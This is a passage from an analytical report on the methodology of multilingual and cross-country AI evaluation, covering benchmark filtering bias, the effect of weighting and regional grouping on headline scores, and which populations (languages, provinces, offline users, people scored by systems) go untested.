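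OpenAI also filtered the questions by testing drafts on four of its own models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and keeping only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for models to improve, but a score of 40% on IndQA doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of ordinary Indian questions wrong, because OpenAI removed the questions that its models found easy.

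The filter also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the first model's developer keeps only the 300 questions its model missed, that model scores 0%. The second model gets about 210 of the 300 right and scores 70%, although the two are equally good. A filter based on several models, whose mistakes partly overlap with those of other models, has a weaker effect in the same direction. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could disadvantage its models against other companies' models.

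OpenAI recommends using IndQA to track progress within one family of models. That is better, but the comparison can still favor the newer model if the older one was used to filter the questions. A newer model that makes different mistakes will do better on the questions the older one missed, even if it is no better overall. Comparing two models released after the filtering largely avoids this. OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to rank languages, because each language has its own questions. A lower score in Odia than in Hindi might only mean that the experts wrote harder questions in Odia.

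Anthropic also chose India a few months later. It opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, the same month it signed the New Delhi commitments. At the time, it described India as the second-largest market for Claude.ai and reported that its Indian revenue had doubled since October. It was working with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation with a large network of data workers, to build evaluations of local tasks in fields such as agriculture and law. Nonprofits that work with farmers and courts would supply the expertise, and Anthropic said it intended to make the evaluations public.

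Market size may explain why Anthropic chose India, but current use doesn't explain the choice of subjects. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Claude's use in India is for computing and mathematics, mostly building and maintaining software. Farmers and people waiting for a court date are probably a small share of its users. Anthropic wants Claude to work for them in future, and already supports a WhatsApp service that gives people updates on their court cases.

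Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project use a different method from IndQA. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, they first interviewed civil-society organisations about what people in fields such as health or farming might ask a chatbot. Karya's workers then expanded the answers into more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages, and people made over 100,000 assessments of the models' responses. Karya criticises many benchmarks for being remote from how people use these systems, and the same criticism could be made of IndQA. If Anthropic's evaluations follow this method, they should be a better guide to ordinary use in India, but a worse test of a model's knowledge of subjects such as temple architecture.

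Two companies that both rank India as a top market can still cover different languages there. Anthropic's effort to improve its training data covered ten Indian languages, including Urdu but not Odia, which is one of the languages in OpenAI's IndQA benchmark. IndQA leaves out Urdu, so it misses Urdu speakers in Lucknow even though they live in a top market for both companies.

### The places that came after India

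OpenAI said it aimed to create similar benchmarks for other languages and regions. In September 2026, ten months after IndQA, the Kazakh language association Qazaq Tili presented a set of evaluations it had developed with OpenAI. Kazakhstan has only about 20 million people, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen Kazakh by working down a list of its largest markets. Kemelova (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* that the partners wrote the tests in Kazakh instead of translating them from English. The tests cover grammar, proverbs, children's literature and safety, among other things, and a separate set of 500 questions covers Kazakh history and culture.

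A government agreement came first. In January, OpenAI included Kazakhstan in the first group of countries in its education programme, along with Estonia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Greece, according to *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education* (2026). The Times of Central Asia reports 165,000 free licences, 100,000 of them for teachers in schools, preschools and vocational colleges. Kazakhstan was also a fast-growing market. Nazarbayev University's *Kazakhstan Ranks Among the World’s Top 30 Countries in Per-Capita ChatGPT Usage* reports a lecture in which an OpenAI manager described Kazakh as one of the platform's fastest-growing languages.

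Any of these could explain the choice, and so could the partner's contribution. Qazaq Tili had collected more than 10 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) from archives, museums and libraries, which saved OpenAI a great deal of work. The order of events fits a ranking of markets that includes growth and government relations as well as size, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had no ranking and simply found a willing partner.

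Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* describes the Amplify Initiative, which collects questions on matters such as chronic disease and misinformation. Google first piloted it in sub-Saharan Africa with Makerere University in Uganda, where 155 experts helped write more than 8,000 queries in seven African languages. It then took the initiative to India. So a large company can begin in places that would rank low on revenue, at least for a research project.

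Tests for India have continued to accumulate, and not all of them come from American companies. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman et al., 2025) compiles 74,166 questions from Indian government and professional exams. It comes from researchers at BharatGen, an Indian developer for which India is the home market rather than a market tier. About 71% of the questions are in English and the rest are in Hindi, so despite its size the test doesn't measure how well a system answers questions in Tamil.

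### Is it right to test the biggest markets first?

The main argument for using market tiers is that testing in a larger market covers more users per dollar. Suppose a good benchmark costs $200,000 to build in any country. Each dollar covers 500 users in a country with 100 million users, but only 2.5 in a country with 500,000. The smaller country would be the better choice only if the benchmark did each user there more than 200 times as much good. That could happen if it prevented a chatbot from spreading incitement during a war, but it seems unlikely for everyday questions about recipes or tax forms. A company is also more likely to fix the faults it finds in a country that brings in money.

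However, the advantage shrinks as more tests are built. The first benchmark in a language can show that a model barely understands it, while the fifth will probably find subtler problems. India already has IndQA, BhashaBench, INDICA and Samiksha. At some point a company would learn more by spending its next $200,000 on Laos than on India, even though the money would reach far fewer people.

Users in low-ranked countries also tend to have less protection from other sources. In 2021 Platformer reported that a country such as Ethiopia might have no fact-checking partners and might not have Facebook's rules translated into all its official languages. The models are likely to be weaker there too. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, which limits how well AI serves billions of people.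 India is one of those countries, so ranking by number of users can still favour people whom ranking by revenue would neglect. Ranking by users helps small, poor countries much less, because they rank low on both measures.

A commercial ranking can also keep a country at the bottom. If a chatbot writes bad Lao, people in Laos will try it and give up. The company can then use the low number of users to justify leaving Lao untested, and never find out that poor quality was the reason. Meta's risk ranking is less exposed to this problem because it uses outside data, such as a conflict database, which can move a country up the list even if Meta has no classifier in its language. But such data measure conditions in the country and can't show how badly a system works there.

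The way Kazakhstan got a benchmark won't work for every country. Kazakhstan had the help of a government that wanted a deal and an association that could open the archives. A country in the middle of a civil war has neither, and an untested system could probably do the most damage there.

A company could keep its tiers and still learn something about the bottom one by testing a few randomly chosen countries in it each year. If a model has a serious fault in 30% of those countries, testing five at random would give the company about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one serious fault. A hundred questions written and marked by local speakers would be enough to reveal that a chatbot can't hold a conversation in Lao, so the company wouldn't need a $200,000 benchmark to find faults this serious.

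## How grouping and weighting change the score

A company that tests its chatbot in several countries will probably want to publish one overall score, which requires deciding how much each country counts. Ranking countries by revenue can affect that score twice, because the ranking can determine both which countries the company tests and how much weight each one gets.

A weighted score is the sum, over all units, of each unit's weight times its accuracy:

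S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the share of questions the chatbot answers correctly in the first unit, w₁ is that unit's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If an evaluator weights countries by users, each country's weight is its users divided by the total number of users in all the countries.

### One chatbot, five scores

Suppose a chatbot is available in four invented countries.

| Country | Accuracy | Users | Share of revenue | Adult population |
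|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50 million | 80% | 200 million |
| B | 85% | 30 million | 15% | 200 million |
| C | 70% | 15 million | 4% | 300 million |
| D | 60% | 5 million | 1% | 300 million |

The user-weighted score is 0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 86.5%. The same test results give very different scores under other weights.

| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 92.2% |
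| Users | 86.5% |
| Each country equally | 77.5% |
| Adult population | 75.0% |
| The worst country only | 60.0% |

The company could publish a score of 92.2% and a critic could publish 60%, both calculated correctly. Weighting makes this much difference because the chatbot is most accurate where the company earns most of its money. If accuracy were unrelated to revenue, weighting by revenue would give the same score as counting each country equally.

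Leaving countries out has a similar effect. If the company tests only A and B, its user-weighted score is 91.3%, almost five points higher than with all four. The two countries cover 80% of the chatbot's users but only 40% of the adults, so how good the coverage is depends on whether the target population is current users or all potential users.

The weights also affect what a company gains by improving its chatbot, because each extra point of accuracy in a country raises the overall score by that country's weight. Under revenue weights, one more point in A adds 0.8 points to the score, while correcting every error in D adds only 0.4, so a team whose bonus depends on that score has almost no reason to work on D. Under population weights, the same improvements add 0.2 points for A and 12 for D.

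The choice of weights can determine which of two versions scores higher. For example, an update might lower accuracy in A to 92%, leave B at 85%, and raise C to 80% and D to 75%. The score then falls from 92.2% to 90.3% when weighted by revenue but rises from 86.5% to 87.3% when weighted by users.

A weighted score can also change because the weights change. Suppose that over a year the chatbot gets two points more accurate in every country, while the number of users in D grows from 5 million to 25 million. The user-weighted score falls from 86.5% to 84.1%, because D now counts for much more. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) describes as a difference between the results for a whole data set and those for its subsets. Keeping last year's weights would give 88.5%, which is the better figure for judging whether the chatbot improved. The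 84.1% is the right figure for how often it now answers its users correctly.

A count of failures may be more useful than any of these averages for deciding what to fix. If every user asks one question, the chatbot gives 2.5 million wrong answers in A, 4.5 million each in B and C, and 2 million in D. A company that ranked countries by failures would start with B and C instead of A, which ranks first by revenue.

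D has the lowest accuracy, but it has the fewest wrong answers because few people there use the chatbot. If every adult in the four countries asked one question and accuracy stayed the same, D would have 120 million wrong answers and A would have 10 million.

### Putting the same countries into different regions

Now suppose the company reports the same test results for two regions instead of four countries, and weights the countries within each region by number of users.

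| Regions | Scores | Gap | Average, counting each region equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 91.3% and 67.5% | 23.8 points | 79.4% |
| AD and BC | 91.8% and 80.0% | 11.8 points | 85.9% |
| AC and BD | 89.2% and 81.4% | 7.8 points | 85.3% |

Grouping C with D shows that one region does badly. If D is grouped with A instead, the best-scoring region contains the worst-scoring country, D, because A has ten times as many users. This change raises the lowest published score from 67.5% to 80%, although the chatbot gives the same answers.

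The company might have an innocent reason for this grouping, such as a language or sales office that A and D share. The World Bank changed regional averages in the same way when it moved Pakistan and Afghanistan to another region, and there is no need to suspect it of hiding anything.

The overall score is 86.5% under all three groupings if each region counts in proportion to its users. Grouping changes the overall score only if the evaluator also changes how much each answer counts, as happens when two regions of different sizes count equally. Readers should therefore check whether an "average across regions" weights regions equally or by number of users.

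### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004) explains in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that the units are called modifiable because many have artificial boundaries, which people can redraw. He distinguishes two effects. The scale effect is the change in results from merging small units into larger ones, such as countries into regions. The zoning effect is the change from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units about the same, as when AD and BC replace AB and CD.

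Wong illustrates the effects of grouping and weighting with 2000 census figures for Washington, D.C. The city as a whole was 69.2% non-white, but the average was 72.4% across its 188 census tracts, 71.8% across its 433 smaller block groups and 56.1% across 27 zip code areas. Weighting each area by its population should have given about 69% every time, so these differences are what we would expect from counting small and large areas equally.

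Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) merged areas at random in simulations and found no substantive effect on means but a strong scale effect on variances, which measure how far the areas differ from one another. The four countries show a similar pattern. Grouping them into regions AB and CD preserves about 80% of the user-weighted variance between countries, while grouping them into AC and BD preserves only 12%. An evaluator who uses the second grouping still gets the correct overall score but misses most of the inequality between countries.

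Relationships between two quantities can change much more. The best-known demonstration is *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients* (1979), in which the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor compared the share of older people in each of Iowa's 99 counties with the Republican share of the vote. The correlation was 0.35, on a scale from −1 (one quantity falls steadily as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together).

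Openshaw and Taylor then merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of ways and recalculated the correlation each time. With 72 zones, the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.93. Someone could therefore have used the same data to argue that older areas leaned Republican or that they leaned the other way.

These are extremes, and a random grouping would usually give a less dramatic result. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* notes that the most common values in Openshaw and Taylor's results were at or near the original correlation. It also repeats the exercise with artificial data on the map of Iowa, starting from the same correlation of 0.35. In one of the more variable cases, 1,000 random groupings into 45 zones gave correlations between 0.15 and 0.49, while 1,000 groupings into ten zones gave correlations between −0.76 and 0.90. The danger is therefore greatest when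 there are only a few large units, as in most regional comparisons of AI systems.

Evaluators rely on correlations of this kind when they claim, for example, that a chatbot does better in richer countries or in languages with more text online. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* warns that no one can predict how a given change of boundaries will affect the relationship between variables. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a pattern across 20 countries will hold when those countries are grouped into five regions, or that any error will be in a known direction.

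Mennis writes that there is no "solution" to the problem, because any summary of data by area creates it. Wong describes a practical response, which is to repeat the analysis with several sets of units and report the range of results. This takes a few minutes for four countries, which can be divided into two regions in seven ways. The lower of the two regional scores ranges from 60%, when D is alone in its region, to 85%, when B is alone.

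Mennis adds that a result that appears at one scale but not at another may still be valid, and may indicate the scale at which its cause operates. If a chatbot's errors differ greatly between language areas but hardly at all between countries that share a language, the likely cause is language, and an evaluator who looked only at countries might miss it.

### From a country's score to a person's

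Country C's score of 70% is an average, and the chatbot may do much better or worse for a particular person there, depending on the language she writes in and the subjects she asks about. Assuming that it will answer 70% of her own questions correctly would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of the individuals in it.

Relationships between groups can be even more misleading. The classic example is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare illiteracy with foreign birth among people aged ten and over. Of the 13.2 million people born abroad, 1.3 million (9.9%) were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy for individuals was weak but positive, at 0.118.

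Robinson calculated the correlation across states between the percentage of people born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate. It was −0.526, so states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. When he grouped the states into the Census Bureau's nine divisions, the correlation was −0.619. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong data for the states and that the correct state figure was −0.46.

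The two results are compatible because immigrants tended to settle in states where existing residents were more literate. Someone with only the state figures could have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans, when the opposite was true.

An AI evaluation could easily produce the same reversal. Migrants often move to rich countries whose main languages chatbots handle well. Countries with more migrants could then have higher scores, even if migrants got worse answers than other residents.

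A country's score limits how low the chatbot's accuracy can be for a large group within it. Mennis describes the method of bounds, which calculates such limits. In country A, 5% of all answers are wrong. If a minority makes up 20% of users and everyone asks the same number of questions, the worst case is that the minority received every wrong answer. A quarter of its answers would then be wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy for that minority must be at least 75%.

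However, accuracy for a minority that makes up 5% of users could be as low as zero. The chatbot could be 95% accurate in country A and still fail on every question from 2.5 million people, which is half the number of users in country D. Only results for smaller groups could rule this out.

### India and the global average

A country sometimes scores well because of where it stands among the other countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, matched the values of 20 countries. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as "an average person" from each country, in 20 languages. The study then compared the results with scores from human respondents on six dimensions, such as individualism.

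On the simplest measure, the distance between the models' answers and the human scores, the models did best for India. But they gave similar answers whichever country they were supposed to represent, and those answers lay near the middle of the scale. India's human scores are also close to the average of all the countries, so the models matched them without adapting to India.

Suppose the global average on some dimension is 50, one country's true score is 53, and another's is 80. A model that answers 50 for every country will be 3 points off for the first and 30 points off for the second, although it has no information about either.

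Sukiennik and colleagues tried to correct for this with a "deviation ratio", which divides a country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country's human scores. A country far from the average gets a high ratio only if the models' scores are close to its human scores. The United States ranks first with 1.99, followed by Germany with 1.13 and Japan with 1.03. India is fourth with 1.02, the same as Spain after rounding.

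Under this formula, a model that gave the global average for every country would have a ratio of 1 everywhere, because it would be exactly as far from each country's scores as the global average is. India's 1.02 is barely better than that. Fifteen of the 20 countries are below 1, which suggests that for most of them the models did worse than they would have by giving the global average.

Sukiennik and colleagues also report that a country's ratio correlates strongly with its economic output and with the amount of web content in its main language. The United States probably accounts for much of both correlations, because its ratio is 1.99 and no other country's is above 1.13. It would be worth recalculating them without the United States, and again for groups of countries, before drawing conclusions about what makes a model fit a country well.

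### Small units and noisy scores

Smaller units reveal differences that larger ones hide, but a fixed budget allows fewer questions for each. Suppose an evaluator can ask 400 questions across the four countries. She could divide them in proportion to users, which gives A 200 questions and D only 20, or ask 100 in each country.

If the evaluator draws the questions at random, the 95% margin of error for a country's score is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For country D, with 60% accuracy and 20 questions, this is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 21 percentage points. D's measured score could easily be anywhere from 39% to 81%, so the evaluator could hardly tell whether the chatbot does worse there than in country C.

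| Margin of error | Questions divided by users | 100 questions per country |
|---|---|---|
| Score for D | ±21 points | ±10 points |
| Overall score, weighted by users | ±3.2 points | ±3.3 points |
| Overall score, weighted by adult population | ±7.5 points | ±4.3 points |

Giving every country the same number of questions barely reduces the precision of the user-weighted score, and it halves the margin of error for D. It also makes the population-weighted score much more reliable, because that score depends heavily on C and D. The number of questions a country gets and its weight in the score are separate decisions, and an evaluator who gives D only 5% of the questions because it has 5% of the users is treating them as one.

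Noise is a particular problem for the worst-group score. Suppose the evaluator instead divides her 400 questions equally among 20 sub-national regions, and the chatbot's true accuracy is 80% in each. With 20 questions per region, the probability that a given region scores 60% or less is about 3.2%. The probability that at least one region does is 1 − 0.968²⁰, so she has about a 48% chance of reporting a worst-group score of 60% or lower for a chatbot that works equally well everywhere. With 100 questions per region, this would almost never happen.

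Always using large units doesn't solve her problem, because they hide real failures. When she splits a unit, at least one part must have a true accuracy no higher than the whole, so splitting can lower the true worst-group score but never raise it. An easy check is to write new questions for the two or three lowest-scoring units and test them again. A unit that scored low by chance will usually score higher the second time, while D will stay near 60%.

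Small panels of people, such as INDICA's five participants per region, cause the same problem as small sets of questions. The margins in the table also hold only if each country's questions come from all parts of that country.

### Which weight answers which question

Each weight is suitable for some purpose, and most disputes over a headline score are really disputes about which purpose matters.

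| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot answer its current users correctly? | Score weighted by users |
| How well does it work where the company earns its money? | Score weighted by revenue |
| How well might it serve all adults in these countries? | Score weighted by adult population |
| How well does it do in the average country? | Score with each country counted equally |
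| Is it failing badly anywhere? | Worst-group score, with its margin of error |
| Where are most of the wrong answers? | Number of wrong answers per country |

Weighting by users assumes that everyone asks about the same number of questions. If users in A ask ten a day and users in D ask one, the share of correct answers will be higher than 86.5%. A company can count the questions in its logs and weight by those instead. An outsider usually has only estimates of user numbers, and should say so.

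The population-weighted score relies on the stronger assumption that people who don't use the chatbot yet would get answers as good as current users do. This is probably too optimistic for D, where only 5 million of 300 million adults use it. The first people to adopt a chatbot in a poor country may well be richer and better at English than the rest. Even so, a government considering putting the chatbot in every clinic should start from this score rather than the user-weighted one.

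Counting countries equally suits an intergovernmental body in which each member has one vote, but it is much less suitable for describing people's experience. The score also depends on how many countries there are. If D split into two countries, each with D's accuracy, the equal-weight score would fall from 77.5% to 74%.

Revenue weights are reasonable in a report to investors. They are misleading when a company uses the resulting 92.2% to tell the public how accurate its chatbot is, because few readers would guess that a user in A counts eight times as much as one in D. None of the weights accounts for how serious the mistakes are. Two million wrong answers about medicine doses in D could matter more than 4.5 million about recipes in B.

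An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, for the same reason that drug researchers specify their pools of countries in advance. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick whichever of the five defensible scores, between 60% and 92.2%, suits them. Publishing the weights and each country's accuracy and number of questions lets a health ministry in D use the 60% accuracy for its own country instead of the overall score.

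## Which populations go untested

Weighting an evaluation's results can't account for people who have no results. People drop out at several stages, so a team that checks only one stage can miss most of those who dropped out.

A hypothetical farmer in the hills of northern Laos speaks Hmong as her first language. A company testing its chatbot will reach her only if it tests in Laos and in Hmong, samples her province, and recruits from a list that could include her. The share of people included at each step can look respectable even if she is left out.

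| Filter | Share who pass | Share of all users left |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests in their country | 80% | 80% |
| It tests in their language | 75% | 60% |
| It samples their part of the country | 70% | 42% |
| Its recruiters could have found them | 50% | 21% |

The company could truthfully report that it tests in countries with 80% of its users, although only 21% of its users could have taken part in the tests. The chatbot may work well for the other 79%, but nobody has tested whether it does.

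### Her country is not on the list

A company that ranks countries by users or revenue will put Laos near the bottom. Grouping countries by region doesn't help, because a team can report a score for Southeast Asia without testing in Laos. To address this, a company can list every country and test in some of the low-ranked ones, chosen at random.

Leaving out poor countries matters partly because many people there use AI. Microsoft estimates that 16.2% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 28.8% in the Global North and 18.8% worldwide, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). For the first quarter, Microsoft (2026) gave 15.4% for the South and 27.5% for the North. The gap grew by half a percentage point, while the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

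If Microsoft's averages weight countries by population, these percentages also imply that an evaluation confined to the North leaves out about two-thirds of the people who use AI. If p is the North's share of the world's working-age people, then 28.8p + 16.2(1 − p) = 18.8, which makes p about 0.21. The South therefore has about 79% of working-age people and 0.79 × 16.2 / 18.8, or roughly 68%, of AI users.

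The estimates are rough. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on its own products and adjusts for access to devices and for mobile use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). People who use AI only on a cheap phone are probably counted mainly through those adjustments. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the figures are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

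Regional averages also conceal large differences. Singapore's rate was 64.3% and Thailand's 13.4%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

The countries with the most users differ from one AI company to another. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 data, the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude use, India for 7.2%, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea for 3.7% each. By January 2026, Anthropic's top five included the United Kingdom but not Brazil. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that Brazil ranks third for ChatGPT, with 5.8% of visitors. A ranking by users could therefore put Brazil in OpenAI's top tier but in Anthropic's second.

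Countries also rank differently by total Claude use than by use relative to working-age population. India ranks second in total use, but Anthropic found that India's use was only 0.27 times what its working-age population would predict. The figure was 0.2 for Nigeria and 4.6 for Singapore.

Test questions come from a much narrower set of places than users do. MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is in English, and developers have often translated it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 50 questions from each subject and judged that 28% of the 2,850 questions required knowledge of a particular culture, place or dialect. Among the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. A Lao translation of MMLU would therefore test a model in Lao with very few questions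 about Laos.

This matters more in some subjects than in others. Annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but about 3% of those in science and mathematics and none in clinical knowledge. Translated physics questions can still test whether a model understands physics in Yoruba. The choice of questions also affected how 14 models ranked. The models changed rank 5.7 times on average on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 times on the others, compared with their order on the whole sample.

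### Her language is not tested

A company that tests its AI system in Laos will probably do so in Lao, the national language. A Hmong farmer there may speak Lao too, but prefer to ask about her health in Hmong. Testing by country leaves her language out because a team that has the resources to test only one language per country will usually pick the largest. Hmong speakers in Vietnam, Thailand and China are left out for the same reason. Kurdish has many times more speakers than Estonian, yet a team that tests the main language of every country will include Estonian and skip Kurdish. An evaluator who lists language areas instead can count Hmong speakers in all four countries together.

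Migrants can go untested whether the unit is a country or a language. Suppose the farmer's sister works in a factory in Thailand. A Thai evaluation will probably use Thai, while a Hmong evaluation written in Laos will have answers about Lao clinics and permits. She needs answers about Thailand in Hmong, so the evaluator has to record language and country of residence separately. The Canadian team that tested Cantonese did this by judging responses against the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

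A team can test a language and still miss some of its dialects. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, warn that people often treat languages as uniform even though dialects are abundant. They also point out that developers don't routinely list the languages a model supports, which makes it hard for outsiders to know which tests to expect.

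The Frontier Model Forum estimates that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The share of people left out is much smaller than the share of languages, since many languages have few speakers and benchmarks tend to include the largest ones. But a list of 20 still leaves out many languages the size of Hmong, which has a few million speakers.

The most detailed recent survey is *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, Microsoft Research India, 2026), which counts 219 languages in 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while 36% of the languages appear in only one. Languages of Oceania, the Americas and Central Asia are almost absent. Only three of the 219 belong to the family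 that includes Thai and Lao.

Fifty-one benchmarks are a small selection. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) examined more than 2,000 non-English benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024, so tests may exist for some of the languages that look neglected. Spanish is one of the best-covered languages, so the low figure for the Americas presumably reflects a gap in Indigenous languages such as Quechua. Mexican users can still go untested if the Spanish questions all come from Madrid, but using language areas causes that omission, and adding countries would fix it.

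Even a language on the list may get very little testing. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the datasets into 15 kinds of task, such as translation, mathematics and safety. The ten languages with the most digital resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 with the fewest typically had one to three. For those 160, more than half of the testing was translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive. A good result on these tasks is little evidence that a chatbot gives safe medical advice. Only four of 23 recent model releases reported multilingual safety tests.

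A language with only one dataset also has no alternative test if a model saw the questions during training. To check for such exposure, Uppadhyay and colleagues compared seven models' performance on original and paraphrased questions. They found signs of it in 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, an older test, and in 1.0% on the newer INCLUDE. They caution that the method depends on another model to write the paraphrases. A low rate in a poorly resourced language may therefore mean only that the paraphrases were bad.

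### Her province is not sampled

A company could recruit all its Hmong speakers in Laos from Vientiane, the capital. Treating the country as a single unit allows this, because every recruit counts towards the same national score.

Random sampling across the country can still leave a small province with little or no testing. If 5% of the population lives in the farmer's province, a random panel of 20 people has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including nobody from there. A panel of 100 would almost certainly include someone from the province, but only about five people, which is too few for a separate score.

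Testing by sub-national region covers populations that would otherwise go untested, if the evaluator sets a minimum number of people for each region and decides the regions' weights in the national score separately.

### The recruiters could not have found her

Recruiters who work online will miss a farmer without internet access even if they sample her province, and the people they do reach there will probably have more schooling than their neighbours. Dias reports that 38% of Africans had a stable internet connection in 2024, compared with about 78% of people in Southeast Asia.

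The size of the resulting error depends on what the system is for. Suppose a health ministry in a country where 38% of people are online puts a chatbot in every clinic. The chatbot answers correctly 85% of the time for patients who are online at home and 60% of the time for the rest, who phrase their questions differently. Testing with an online panel would give a score of 85%, but accuracy across all patients would be about 70%.

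War and power cuts can also exclude people. Peppin and colleagues describe examples from Aya, a project in which volunteers around the world helped build multilingual models and datasets. Power cuts and poor connections shortened online meetings. A group of 35 volunteers working on Burmese stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar, and the volunteer who led the Armenian work left because of a conflict there.

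This problem comes from the sampling frame, so smaller geographic divisions don't solve it. An evaluator has to recruit by conditions of use, for example by reserving places for people with basic phones or little schooling and then seeking them out. Field staff in the Nepali health study did some of this by recruiting in mothers' groups and community meetings. Readers usually can't tell whether a team recruited this way. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks in the Microsoft survey include any information about their annotators' backgrounds, such as where they came from.

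### The developer cannot see her

A farmer in Laos might use a company's model without visiting its website. Suppose a charity in Vientiane builds a telephone health service on the company's API, and the farmer calls it. The requests reach the company from the charity's server, which could be in Singapore, so the company may count one customer in Singapore and no users in Laos.

If the charity runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer receives no requests. Dias argues that such models are especially valuable in developing countries because local organisations can adapt them more cheaply. The missing users are therefore probably concentrated in countries that already look unimportant to the developer. Official language lists may not show these users either. Peppin and colleagues report that multilingual users relied heavily on models from Mistral,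 a French company that claimed to support only a few languages.

Market tiers based on user counts cause this omission. The charity is better placed to correct it because it knows who calls and in which languages, and can test under those conditions. However, it may not be able to pay for a test.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has proposed several statistics that AI companies could calculate from their existing logs. Each would help reveal a different group that country totals don't show.

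| What a company could calculate | Whom it would help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Use on cheap and expensive handsets | Poorer users |
| Share of use through phone apps, voice or text messages, including other organisations' services | People who don't use the company's own website |
| Language of requests in each country, compared with people's first languages | Speakers of local languages |
| Failed or abandoned requests by language | People who tried the system and gave up |
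| Rural and urban use in each country | People outside the cities |

The Center argues that averages for poor countries mostly describe their rich residents. For example, Claude users in countries with low adoption are more likely to use it for programming, which suggests they aren't typical of the population. The Center expects that a large share of use in low-income countries comes from people with computers or expensive phones, and that some local apps have many users. Its team found that a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search.

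Even with these statistics, a company that found no requests in Hmong couldn't tell whether Hmong speakers had no internet connection, had never heard of the chatbot or had chosen to write in Lao.

### She never uses the system at all

An AI system can affect people who never use it. If a ministry uses a model to decide which families a social worker visits, the social worker is the user, but the children in the families the model assesses have the most at stake. An evaluator who defines the target population as users will leave out these children, whichever geographic unit the evaluation covers. Defining the population as everyone the system scores or affects would include them.

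*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk, using 280 pieces of information about each child and their family. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, did the audit in 2019 and 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and the paper doesn't name the country.

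They identify four patterns of failure, and this model had all of them. First, the government presented the score as a child's risk of harm, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers had tried five possible prediction targets and chosen the one the model could predict best. Children whose suffering never came to the agency's attention didn't count as cases.

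Second, the published performance measure of 0.94 was misleading. A value of 1 means that the model ranks every child whom the state later separated from their family above every other child. But the state separated only about 3 in 1,000 children, and the system raised an alert for the 5% with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, that means 300 separations and 5,000 alerts. The model flagged 73% of the 300, or 219 children, and missed 81. About 4,780 of the alerts were for children whom the state would not have separated.

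Third, every month the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing. Migrant children were probably under-represented in the data too, because many had no national identification number. The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, possibly only because the state had less data on foreign children.

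The developers left Indigenous status, a sensitive characteristic, out of the model, but it still predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for other children.

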